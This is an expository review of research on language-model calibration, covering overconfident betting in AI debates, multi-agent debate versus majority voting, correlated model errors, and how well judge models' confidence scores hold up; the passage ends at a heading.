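Suppose that a bettor has $100 and the bet pays even money, so that a winner gains the amount staked and a loser forfeits it. Someone who cares only about the average gain should stake the full $100 whenever the chance of winning is above 50%. Someone who wants their money to grow as fast as possible over many such bets should follow a rule known as the Kelly criterion, which for a chance *p* above one half gives

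$$\text{share to stake} = 2p - 1$$

By this rule, a 75% chance of winning justifies a stake of $50, and a stake of $73 implies a chance of about 86%. A bettor who stakes $73 could therefore be more than 73% confident. If the money is imaginary and losing it has no consequences, a large bet may show little more than enthusiasm.

When the prompt stated a 50% chance of winning, the models bet 50.0 on average, which suggests that they treated the scale as a probability. A bettor with even chances can expect no gain from an even-money bet, and one who dislikes risk would stake nothing. The models may have copied the number from the prompt, but even then they used it as a percentage chance rather than a sum to risk.

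The dollar framing could partly explain the high opening bets, but it less easily explains why the bets rose, because it stayed the same throughout. To explain the rise, it would have to make the models more willing to stake money as the debate went on, even though their estimated chances of winning hadn't changed. This might happen because a closing speech calls for bolder claims, and that boldness could carry over into the bet. Running the same debates but asking for a probability instead of a bet would test this.

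A smaller experiment raises more doubt about the 72.9% average opening bet than the dollar framing does. In a version with four rounds, five of the models opened at an average of 49.7%. The same five averaged about 73% at the opening of the main experiment, so something in the setup other than the choice of models must have moved the opening bets by more than 20 points. Until someone identifies it, the 72.9% average is best read as the result of one setup rather than as a general property of these models.

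### Betting before reading the reply

When a model placed a bet, it could see its own latest speech but not the opponent's speech from the same round, so in the opening round it had seen nothing from the opponent.

An honest forecaster would allow for not having seen the opponent's speech. In the example with strong and weak speeches, each side also knew only its own speech, and the average was still 50%. So the missing information doesn't justify the high bets, but it could well have helped cause them if the models judged their own speeches and gave too little thought to what the opponent might be writing.

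*Are People Excessive or Judicious in Their Egocentrism?*, by Windschitl, Rose and colleagues, describes how people in competitions tend to give more weight to information about themselves than to information about their rivals. This makes them too optimistic about winning when conditions are easy for everyone and too pessimistic when conditions are hard for everyone. The tendency may be partly rational, because people usually have more reliable information about themselves. Writing a fluent speech on a policy motion is easy for any of the ten models, so the same tendency would make both sides expect to win. It would also make both sides expect to lose at a task that language models do badly, but Prasad and Nguyen didn't test such a task.

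The opponent's missing speech is a less convincing explanation for the rise in bets. At the opening bet, a model had seen only its own first speech. At the closing bet, it had seen three of its own speeches and two of its opponent's, so its information was much more balanced. If one-sided information were the whole cause, the bets should have moved closer to 50 over the debate.

The bets could still have risen if a model added a little confidence for each speech it wrote and subtracted too little for each speech it read. The latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues gives some support to the first part, since Gemma 3 12B became more confident in an answer just from seeing that the answer was its own. But the same model overreacted to opposing advice, so a debater that behaved this way should have lost confidence after the opponent's rebuttal. A bare statement that another model disagrees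 may affect a model differently from an argument it has just been told to refute. Having each side bet once more after both had read all six speeches would show how much of the excess comes from the missing speech.

### Inconsistent judges

Prasad and Nguyen also had AI judges decide who won. The judges were unanimous in only 38.3% of the debates. The side that opposed the motion won 71.7% of all the debates, perhaps because the judges favored it or because the six motions were easier to attack than to defend.

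Neither the opposition's advantage nor disagreement among judges can explain the high bets. If the models had known that the opposition wins 72% of the time, the opposition should have bet 72 and the other side 28, which still averages 50. Disagreement among judges makes a debate harder to predict, so it should have moved bets closer to 50.

Identifying the most overconfident models depends on the judges' verdicts. A model that bet 80 and won 70% of its debates looks nearly calibrated, but its win rate may depend more on its assigned side or the judges than on how well it argued. The zero-sum calculation is therefore much stronger evidence than a comparison of each model's bets with its win rate.

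### Comparison with human debaters

Human debaters are overconfident too. In *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance*, Meer and Van Wesep (2007) compared US college debaters' predictions of success with their results in their rounds. Experienced debaters predicted their results more accurately than beginners but were still overconfident. According to Prasad and Nguyen, the debaters in that study gave themselves a 65% chance of winning on average, with a standard deviation of 35.1 points.

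The average is 8 points lower than the opening bet of models that faced a different model, and about the same as the opening bet of models that faced a copy of themselves. Subtracting 50 from the average would give an overconfidence of 15 points, but this would be correct only if the debaters who answered won half their rounds. The zero-sum calculation needs both sides of each debate. If more strong debaters than weak ones answered, they would have had good reason to expect more wins than losses.

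The spread is the more striking difference. If every debater had given a chance of 50% or more, an average of 65% would have limited the standard deviation to

$$\sqrt{(65-50)(100-65)} \approx 22.9$$

The human debaters' forecasts could have a standard deviation of 35.1 only if a fair number of them expected to lose. They could therefore at least distinguish rounds that looked lost from rounds that looked won, and their accuracy increased with experience, which suggests that these distinctions carried some information. In the 60 debates between different models, all 120 closing bets were above 50. Since the models always predicted a win, only the size of their bets could carry information about the outcome.

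A field experiment with human debaters helps separate the effect of being assigned a side from general optimism about one's skill. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, which assigned sides at random. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, answered a survey, debated for about an hour, and answered another survey before learning the result.

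In one question, debaters estimated the probability that the side in favor of the motion would win most of the other debates on the same motion, held in parallel rooms. The estimate excluded their own debate, so confidence in their own speaking did not affect it. Because debaters were randomly assigned to sides, the two sides' average estimates should have been equal. Before the debate, those assigned to argue for the motion gave a probability about 6 percentage points higher than those assigned to argue against it. After the debate, the gap was about 8 points.

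In the zero-sum calculation, a gap of 6 points means that the two sides' confidence in their own positions added up to 106%, an excess of 3 points per side. After the debate, the excess was 4 points per side. When the models debated copies of themselves without the 50% statement, their excess was 14 to 25 points, but their bets also covered how well they had argued, so the figures don't measure quite the same thing.

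Schwardmann and colleagues paid for accuracy with a rule based on the Brier score, so debaters had the best chance of winning a cash prize if they reported honestly. A dollar bet doesn't reward honesty in this way. At the two online tournaments, they compared prizes of 5 and 50 euros. The larger prize had no statistically significant effect on the gap, so the debaters seem to have believed what they reported.

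Hearing the other side didn't close the gap for human debaters either, even though they listed more arguments for the opposing side after the debate than before it. The increase from 6 to 8 points is too uncertain to count as real. The models' bets rose by 7 to 11 points over a debate, and the human results show no clear increase of that size.

Part of the effect in human debaters arose because they put more work into finding arguments for their own side and didn't fully allow for this when judging how strong each side was. A model assigned a side is in a similar position, since almost everything it writes supports that side, but Prasad and Nguyen's experiment doesn't test whether the models' confidence has the same source.

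### Private reasoning and the bets

A model might bet high for reasons other than its assessment of the debate, such as playing a confident advocate. Prasad and Nguyen looked for signs of this by comparing each bet with the private reasoning that came with it. A bet of 85 would count as a mismatch if the model's reasoning described an even contest.

Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the comparisons and found mismatches in 13.9% of cases when bets were private and 13.8% when they were public. If the models had raised their bets to impress an opponent, mismatches should have been more common when the opponent could see the bets.

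Mismatches can't account for most of the overconfidence. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every mismatched bet was 100 when the reasoning behind it supported a 50% chance. Each of those bets would be 50 points too high, but they made up only 13.9% of the total, so they would raise the average by about 7 points. Identical models with private bets finished an average of 25 points above 50. Most of the excess must therefore come from bets that the rater found consistent with the reasoning, so the reasoning was overconfident too.

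The mismatch rate is uncertain because it depends on the judgment of one language model, which was also one of the ten debaters. A phrase such as "a slight advantage" could fit a bet of 55 or 70, so another rater might count different cases as mismatches. Even when the reasoning and the bet agree, the reasoning may not explain the bet, since a model could choose a high number for some other reason and write an explanation that fits it.

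### Evidence from later models

No replication of the betting experiment with 2026 models had been found by October 2026, so the results apply to models from early 2025. Some later models have been well calibrated on questions with known answers, but those tests had no opponent or assigned side. Even in the older models, some changes to the prompt reduced the rise in confidence.

The closest later evidence comes from debates in which models are allowed to change their answers. *CRAwDAD* (2025) had two models, one of them Qwen3, debate questions about cause and effect, and reports that a model's confidence did not fall when it defended its answer against criticism. The bets also did not fall under attack, but the models in *CRAwDAD* named no dollar amounts and did not have to defend one side. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than the bets, because a model that keeps its answer may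 be right to do so.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that the confidence models stated in the second round correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence and at only 0.10 with whether they were correct. Exchanging arguments again did little to bring confidence into line with the facts, but confidence mainly persisted in this study, while it grew in Prasad and Nguyen's.

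## Debates in which models exchange answers and may revise them

In a debate where models may revise their answers, no model has a side to defend, so each can change its answer when it meets a good objection. For each study, it matters whether accuracy rose during the exchange and whether confidence rose by more than accuracy, since growing confidence is not a fault if the answers improve as much.

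### One debate, step by step

In *CRAwDAD*, two open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, debated 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. In one question, an elite institution admits students for talent or hard work, and the two traits have a correlation of −0.66 among admitted students. The models had to answer whether talent affects how hard-working someone is.

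1. A random draw picks the first speaker, which gives an answer, its reasoning and a confidence. Here Qwen3 answers no.
2. The other model reads this and looks for flaws. If it agrees, the debate ends. DeepSeek-R1 answers yes, because the correlation is large.
3. The first speaker reads the objection and may defend or change its answer. Qwen3 replies that the admission process creates the correlation, since a less talented student has to work harder to get in.
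4. The second speaker answers once more, and the debate stops whether or not the two agree. DeepSeek-R1 changes its answer to no, which is correct.

Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3 and from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy after debate was higher than Qwen3's before it, so the gain can't come only from the weaker model copying the stronger one. Accuracy rose most on the hardest questions, those about what would have happened under different circumstances, by 9 points for Qwen3 and 12 for DeepSeek-R1.

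Confidence rose sharply once the two models agreed. A second speaker that accepted the first answer was very confident in it even when the first speaker had not been, and a model that gave up its own answer usually became more confident in its opponent's. The paper shows these increases only in charts, so they can't be compared exactly with the gain in accuracy. The prompt told the first speaker to be confident, because in early trials the models had doubted themselves at length. The researchers did not run the debates without that instruction, so it may partly explain the high initial confidence.

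However, debate corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence. If each model spoke first about half the time, first speakers gave roughly 1,900 wrong answers across all confidence levels, so debate corrected at least three in ten of the very confident ones.

### What agreement is worth

Whether agreement justified the models' high confidence depends on how independent their answers were. If two models each answer a two-option question correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. They therefore agree 58% of the time, and the agreed answer is right in about 84% of those cases (0.49/0.58). If their errors coincide completely, they always agree, and the agreed answer is right 70% of the time, as often as one model alone.

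Most cases lie in between. If *p* is each model's accuracy and ρ is the correlation between their errors,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)}{1 - 2p(1-p)(1-\rho)}$$

If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the models agree 79% of the time, and when they agree, they are right 75% of the time. They agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, but their agreement loses most of its value as evidence that the answer is right.

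Agreement alone also shouldn't raise average confidence. When the two independent models disagree, exactly one of them is right, so each should lower its confidence to 50%. Averaged over all questions, their confidence is then 0.58 × 0.84 + 0.42 × 0.50 ≈ 0.70, the same as before the exchange. A model that becomes more confident after agreement but no less confident after disagreement will end up too confident unless the exchange also improves its answers. The models in *CRAwDAD* behaved much this way, but their answers did improve, so the rise in average confidence was at least partly justified.

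The two models' answers were far from independent, because the second speaker had read the first one's answer. On the hardest questions, Qwen3 was right 71.5% of the time before debate and DeepSeek-R1 67.9%. If they had answered independently, they would have agreed on 58% of those questions, and their agreed answers would have been right 84% of the time. In fact they agreed at once on about three quarters of the questions. If the second speaker was as accurate as when it spoke first, that rate of agreement implies that about 76% of the agreed answers were right. This estimate is rough, since reading another answer may change a model's accuracy, but 76% accuracy would justify only a modest rise in confidence.

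### How often different models make the same mistake

Even models that never see each other's answers may make the same mistakes, because they may share training data and methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. The most extreme pair it describes is Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly stated relationship. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions in one collection, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Even if both had answered every other question correctly, the answers they agreed on would have been right only about 78% of the time.

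That study also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. This complicates using stronger models to make debate safer. They are wrong less often, but comparing their answers is less likely to reveal the errors they do make.

Many models can agree on the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in the ten-option test MMLU-Pro, that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had picked wrong options at random, the most popular one should have been chosen by about 23% of them. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 of them did. Some of these cases may be errors in the answer key, which would produce the same pattern.

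Measuring how often models agree when both are wrong leaves out how often both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for both by calculating, among all pairings in which at least one model is wrong, the share in which both give the same wrong answer. This share is 0.09/0.51, or 18%, for the two independent models with 70% accuracy, and 100% for two models whose errors coincide.

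### The case that voting does most of the work

A vote takes the most common answer from several models that answer separately, without seeing each other's arguments. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that voting accounts for most of the gain that other researchers had credited to debate.

Their theory treats each model as a set of weights on the possible answers. A model picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight, reads the answers from the last round, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for every model that gave it. Let *W* be the total weight, *p* the share of it on the right answer, and *n* the number of answers the model reads. If those *n* answers are also right with average probability *p*, the expected share after one round is

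$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{pW + np}{W + n} = p$$

Suppose five identical models each put a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one, so *p* is 60%. After each round, every model adds 1 to an answer's weight for each model that gave it. On average three of the five answer correctly, which makes the right answer's new share of the weight (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), still 60%. The share rises to 73% if all five are right and falls to 47% if only one is. Mathematicians call such a process, in which the expected next value equals the current one, a martingale.

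Unlike debate, a majority vote favors whichever answer the models are more likely to give. If five models answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. Under the theory, this falls to 67.5% if the models debate for one round before voting, because all five have then read the same answers, and wrong ones can mislead them all at once.

The result assumes that models count answers and ignore the reasons given for them, that every answer counts equally, and that the answers a model reads are on average as reliable as its own belief. The last assumption holds for copies of one model that all read each other. Relaxing the first two would matter more, since debate is meant to give good arguments more weight than bad ones.

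Choi and colleagues tested debates among five copies of Qwen2.5 7B, and among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, on seven sets of questions. The table compares the debates with a simple vote. The columns that exclude the arithmetic set show averages of the paper's results on the other six.

| | Qwen, all seven sets | Qwen, without arithmetic | Llama, all seven sets | Llama, without arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
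| One model | 72.1% | 70.5% | 62.0% | 60.2% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 73.4% | 69.3% | 67.2% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 71.1% | 67.6% | 64.7% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 73.2% | 72.4% | 69.7% |

For Qwen, the whole advantage of voting over two rounds of debate comes from arithmetic problems. Voting got 99% of those right, compared with 81% for a single copy and 76% for two rounds of debate. The loss from debate is much larger than the theory predicts. For Llama, voting leads by 2.5 points even without arithmetic. Both models did worse with more rounds of debate.

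With a larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, voting and the best debates scored nearly the same on two question sets. Debate did better in one test that used personas such as "doctor" and "psychologist" to answer medical questions, scoring 84.2% after two rounds, compared with 82.4% for a vote.

Choi and colleagues also changed the debate rules to preserve correct answers. When they blocked any revision of them, average accuracy rose above 82%, but this requires knowing the right answers in advance. Rules that don't require this, such as keeping any answer that matched the majority, were more accurate on average than ordinary debate but less accurate than a plain vote, which scored 76.9%.

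### Where debate adds something

In the strongest reply so far, *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption that models only count answers. They focus on questions where at least one model has the right answer but the majority is wrong. Debate can recover the right answer to these questions, where a vote always fails, but it helps overall only if it doesn't overturn too many right majorities. Whether self-review helps depends on the same trade-off between fixing errors and replacing right answers with wrong ones.

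To test whether models respond to reasons, Zhao and colleagues took arguments for right and wrong answers, removed every mention of the answer itself, and matched them in length. Qwen3 4B and OLMo 3 7B both gave the right answer more probability after reading the correct reasoning than after reading the wrong reasoning. Because the arguments didn't state an answer, the models could not have done this by counting votes. In another test, three short messages supporting the right answer raised average accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%, with most of the gain coming from OLMo. This is weaker evidence that models respond to reasons, because a model that simply followed the majority would also improve when the majority was always right.

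Most of debate's lead over voting in tests of Qwen3 4B came from one question set. Ordinary debate among copies of the model averaged 74.8% over eight sets, and a vote among 20 answers averaged 71.6%. On one of those sets, 60 questions about moral judgement, debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Without that set, debate's lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. An older model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no gain from debate, as the martingale theory would predict.

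Zhao and colleagues separated the effect of debate from the effect of how the final answer is chosen. They used the same procedure after every round, a vote followed by a judgement from the model. This procedure raised the accuracy of the initial answers only from 76.1% to 76.5%, but accuracy reached 78.3% after two rounds of debate and 78.5% after three. Exchanging answers therefore added about 2 percentage points on average in these tests, which included groups of slightly altered models that the researchers had chosen to cover different questions. The researchers concluded that debate can beat voting when a right answer is available and the models can recognize it, but that debate can also discard right answers.

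*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what a model learns from another's answer. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training can add what is missing, a private critique of the other answers that tends to favor the truth.

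### Copies that come to agree

None of these voting studies shows what happens to stated confidence, but Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured both confidence and accuracy in *The Cost of Consensus*. Each team was ten copies of one small model (Qwen2.5 7B, Ministral 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B) answering hard maths problems (GSM-Hard) and hard university-level questions (MMLU-Hard). In the debates, each copy read the other nine answers, with their reasoning and confidence, and revised its own over two rounds. In the comparison condition, each copy revised its answer the same number of times without reading the others'. Both conditions ended with a vote.

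Values in the table are in percentage points. "Separation" is the mean confidence in right answers minus the mean confidence in wrong ones, and "gain from voting" is the team's accuracy minus its members' mean accuracy.

| | Overconfidence, debate | Overconfidence, alone | Separation, debate | Separation, alone | Gain from voting, debate | Gain from voting, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | 41.8 | 43.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 7.0 |
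| Ministral, maths | 83.7 | 60.6 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| Llama, maths | 52.4 | 56.0 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 2.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen, university | 35.2 | 31.3 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Ministral, university | 39.9 | 34.7 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama, university | 40.9 | 43.4 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 5.3 |

Debate did not consistently make these models more overconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy was larger than in the comparison condition in three rows and smaller in the other three. Confidence also had little room to rise. Before reading any other answers, Qwen's copies averaged 99.1% confidence when right and 97.6% when wrong. Ministral's gap on maths is very large because its accuracy fell sharply, while its confidence was near 98% in both conditions.

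Debate further weakened the already weak link between confidence and correctness in all six rows, and it made the vote less useful in five of them. For Qwen on maths, the average copy was slightly more accurate after debate (56.1%) than after revising alone (54.0%), but the team was less accurate (58.8% against 61.0%). The copies had come to make the same mistakes, so the vote had fewer independent errors to cancel.

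No team scored higher after debate than after separate revision, although the differences for Llama could have been due to chance. Reading the other answers used two to three times as many tokens. The maths prompt had limited the first answers to a few lines, which probably explains why revising helped much more here than in most trials of self-review.

#### How far this is conformity

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the loss to *conformity*, meaning that models adopt the majority's answer without checking it. They report that Qwen's copies matched the most common answer from the previous round 85.5% of the time on the university questions. But on average 87.2% of a team already shared its most common answer before the debate began. If the measure includes copies that already held the most common answer, it is weak evidence of conformity.

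On those questions, agreement within Qwen's teams was 90.1% after debate and 81.7% after separate revision. For Llama on maths, the figures were 67.6% and 46.5%, respectively. Seeing the other copies' answers clearly increased agreement without making the teams more accurate.

Debate between copies of a model often moved them towards the right answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that on maths questions, Qwen's copies abandoned 6.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.8% of their wrong ones. On the university questions, however, Llama's copies abandoned 21.4% of their right answers and corrected 15.8% of their wrong ones. Ministral's copies abandoned 70% of their right answers on maths. On the maths questions that Ministral's teams got right when the copies revised separately but wrong when they debated, an average of 4.8 of the ten copies had started with the right answer.

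Ministral's teams also agreed less on maths after debate, so simple conformity can't explain that collapse. Reading long passages of other models' reasoning may have disrupted Ministral's own. This disruption may happen even when the reasoning is sound, and it differs from the overreaction to a bare opposing opinion that Kumaran and colleagues measured. In a control condition, Bertalanič and Fortuna gave each copy answers to unrelated problems. Ministral did badly there too, though less badly than in debate, while Qwen scored 63.2%, better than after reading relevant answers.

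Different models, like copies of one model, can persuade each other to accept false answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna cite a 2025 study by Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, in which debate could reduce accuracy over time even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because models switched from right answers to wrong ones. *CRAwDAD* reports the opposite result for two different reasoning models, which improved their answers far more often than they made them worse. The experiments differ in model size, training and the mix of models, so they don't show which of the three matters.

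### Sharing confidence scores

Telling each model how confident the others are can help a debate reach the right answer. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) used a prompt that told debaters to pay special attention to confidence scores and to examine answers with low scores further. In *CRAwDAD*, models were more likely to change their answers when the opponent was more confident. The experiment can't show whether this was because more confident opponents gave better critiques or because the models responded to the confidence score itself.

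The counting model shows when shared scores should help. Suppose that each answer adds weight in proportion to its confidence, so that a right answer adds *u* on average and a wrong one adds *v*. In the example with weights of 6 and 4 and five answers, the typical share on the right answer after one round is

$$p' \approx \frac{6 + 3u}{10 + 3u + 2v}$$

If right answers are given with full confidence (*u* = 1) and wrong ones with half (*v* = 0.5), the share rises from 60% to 64%. With the averages from Qwen's copies before debate, *u* = 0.991 and *v* = 0.976, it rises to 60.1%. Sharing confidence barely helps when the two values are that close, and it will do harm if a model is more confident when it is wrong.

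Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained models to state calibrated confidence from 0 to 10 and to use the scores given by other models. They also started debates from a more varied set of answers, so that at least one was more likely to be right. They report that their methods beat both ordinary debate and a majority vote on six sets of questions. The training also rewarded correct answers, which could itself improve results, so the best test of sharing answers and confidence compares debate with a majority vote among the same trained models.

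*Remember and Reweight* (2026) estimates a debater's reliability from how often its position was right in similar past debates, rather than from its stated confidence. This requires past debates with known outcomes, but a model gains no advantage by always reporting 98% confidence.

### Whether token probabilities reveal a bad argument

A model's stated confidence may barely vary even when its output probabilities are still informative. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two copies of GPT-4o-mini in fixed roles. The Constructor argued for a range of scores for a student essay, and the Auditor looked for weaknesses in that argument. GPT-5-mini then rated the reasoning of both and flagged critical failures such as invented evidence or serious contradictions.

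Token probabilities detected the Constructor's flagged failures with an AUROC of 0.804 and the Auditor's with 0.634. Their average correlation with the judge's ratings was also higher for the Constructor, at 0.34 compared with 0.18 for the Auditor. Keramati and colleagues suggest that supporting a position is more predictable than criticizing one, because a critic has many possible objections. The Auditor's token probabilities were about 0.05 lower than the Constructor's through the middle of its responses. An unusual but sound objection could therefore look uncertain.

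These values are probably too high, because the researchers computed many summaries of the token probabilities, such as the average over the opening or closing words, and reported the one that worked best for each result. With so many measures tested on the same data, some can do well by chance. The difference between the roles is somewhat more reliable, because the researchers selected measures the same way for both, but it comes from two sets of essays and one generating model.

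The target was also the judge's opinion. The paper plans tests on maths and factual questions but reports none, so it doesn't show that token probabilities can be used to find wrong answers in a debate. If the difference between the roles holds on those questions too, the probabilities would be least informative about the objections, which a model has to assess when deciding whether to change its answer.

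## Tests of models that judge another model's answer

Keramati and colleagues relied on a *judge model*, a model that grades an answer or decides a debate. Developers use judge models widely because they are faster and cheaper than human graders. To test one, researchers give it a question with either one answer to grade or two to choose between. The model gives a verdict and its confidence in it, and the researchers compare both with a label from people or from a known solution.

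### When human labellers disagree

Disagreement among human labellers can make a well-calibrated judge look overconfident. Suppose that a judge's verdicts are right with probability *a*, and that each label is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the judge. The judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = a - e(2a-1)$$

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a judge that states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time will match the labels only 74% of the time, so it will look overconfident by 16 percentage points. Wrong labels don't change the measured accuracy of a judge that is right half the time, but they lower it most for the most accurate judges.

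Measured accuracy can also be too high if the judge and the labellers share a weakness, such as a preference for longer answers, because they will make the same mistakes.

Some comparisons, such as which of two poems is better, have no right answer. If labellers split 60 to 40, a judge that gives the majority's choice a 60% probability is well calibrated about what the next labeller will choose. A researcher who records only the majority's choice loses the split, and may rate a judge that gives that choice 95% as better. The studies below mostly avoid this problem because their questions have known answers.

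### The size of the gap

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other contains a subtle error. They measured each model's confidence by asking it for a number from 0 to 100, by counting how many of ten samples gave the same verdict, and, for eight models, by reading the token probabilities of the two options.

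The table shows seven of the models. Accuracy is from the runs with stated confidence, and ECE is in percentage points.

| | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, agreement of ten samples | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 77.4% | 11.8 | 13.0 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 | 18.5 | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 34.5 | not reported |
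| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

The more accurate judges were generally better calibrated, but even the best had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 12 points when they stated their confidence. Measuring confidence by agreement among ten samples made Claude Sonnet 4 look much worse calibrated, because its samples almost always gave the same verdict, even when that verdict was wrong.

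The results for the weakest judges need caution because four of the 14 models scored between 20% and 42%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, and the paper doesn't explain why. A model may have received credit only if it chose the right answer in both orders of presentation, in which case random guessing would score 25%. A judge that guessed and stated 50% confidence would then have an ECE of 25 points, so some of the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy might come from the scoring rule.

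### What the TH-Score adds

ECE averages over all verdicts, but a company that uses a judge may care mainly about the verdicts it would accept without checking. Tian and colleagues propose the *TH-Score* for this purpose. It uses only verdicts with confidence within a distance ε of 0% or 100%, usually 10 points:

$$\text{TH-Score} = \left(e^{\,\text{acc}-0.5}-1\right)\times \text{share}$$

Here "acc" is the accuracy of those verdicts, "share" is the percentage of all verdicts they make up, and *e* is the base of natural logarithms. GPT-4.1 had 38% of its verdicts in this range and got 83.5% of them right, so the formula gives 15.1. The paper's table lists 7.55, and its values are generally half of what the formula gives, which doesn't affect the ranking.

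Both numbers behind the score depend on the cutoff, ε. At 5 points, only about four of GPT-4.1's 350 verdicts qualified, and all of them were right. At 15 points, 74% qualified, but only 69% of those were right. Small changes in the cutoff therefore decide whether GPT-4.1's confidence is useful, and ECE doesn't show this.

A judge's accuracy in the 10-point range and the share of its verdicts that fall there are more useful when reported separately, because combining them into one score loses some information. A version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had 59% of its verdicts in the range and got 71% of those right, for a score of 13.9. That is close to GPT-4.1's 15.1, although 29% of the Llama model's verdicts in the range were wrong, compared with 17% of GPT-4.1's. The score is also positive whenever accuracy in the range is above 50%, even if the judge is overconfident by 20 points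 or more.

### Whether a correction works on another task

A user who has labelled answers can correct a judge's confidence with a formula fitted to them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether such a correction still works when the judge moves to a different task. They mainly compared two formulas for turning a score *s* into a corrected one:

$$\text{temperature scaling: } \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(s)}{T}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{Platt scaling: } \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(s)+b\bigr)$$

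The logit is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and σ turns it back into a probability. With *T* = 2, temperature scaling lowers 90% to 75%, raises 10% to 25% and leaves 50% unchanged. Platt scaling can also raise or lower every score through *b*.

The 13 judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12 open models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters. They graded small models' answers on eight tasks, including school maths, programming and summarization, with 40 answers per task. The researchers fitted each correction on 24 answers from one task and tested it on 24 from another, across 1,176 combinations of judge, answering model and task pair.

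The main results cover eight of the small judges and 448 combinations. The average Brier score before correction was 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always stating 50%.

| Correction | Fitted on | Change in Brier score | Combinations made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | One other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt | 16 answers from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature | One other task | −0.147 | 13% |
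| Temperature | All seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 answers from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Most of the contrast that Afrin and Shihab emphasize, between 34% and 9%, comes from the choice of formula. Those two rows differ in both the formula and the data, but with temperature scaling, fitting on the new task lowered the share made worse only from 13% to 9%, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. The formula probably matters because Platt scaling's *b* reflects how often answers were right on the old task, and that rate may be very different on the new one.

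Corrections fitted on another task may do more harm to better judges. For the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task made 55% of combinations worse. It also worsened Claude Sonnet 4.5's Brier score from 0.232 to about 0.284, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 answers from the new task improved it to about 0.180. The Claude result comes from only one judge, but a bad correction can do more damage when a judge's scores are already fairly good.

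Checking whether the judged answers are right about as often on both tasks doesn't reliably predict whether a judge's scores will stay calibrated on the new one. For example, a judge might give half the answers on the old task a score of 25% and half a score of 75%, with both scores perfectly calibrated. If on the new task the answers scored 25% are right 75% of the time and those scored 75% are right 25% of the time, half the answers are still right overall, but every score is off by 50 percentage points. In the experiment, the difference in accuracy between the tasks had a correlation of 0.25 with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling, and 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

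Afrin and Shihab recommend labelling a few answers from the new task and fitting temperature scaling to them. They also derived a formal test for failed corrections, but it detected only 13% of the failures even with 1,024 labelled answers.

Even the best correction leaves the small judges with an average Brier score of about 0.243, barely better than always stating 50%. A user must also choose a new cutoff after a correction. When the researchers kept a cutoff of 50%, Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks cut the share of answers the judge accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the average loss from its decisions.

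### Early tests of debate judges

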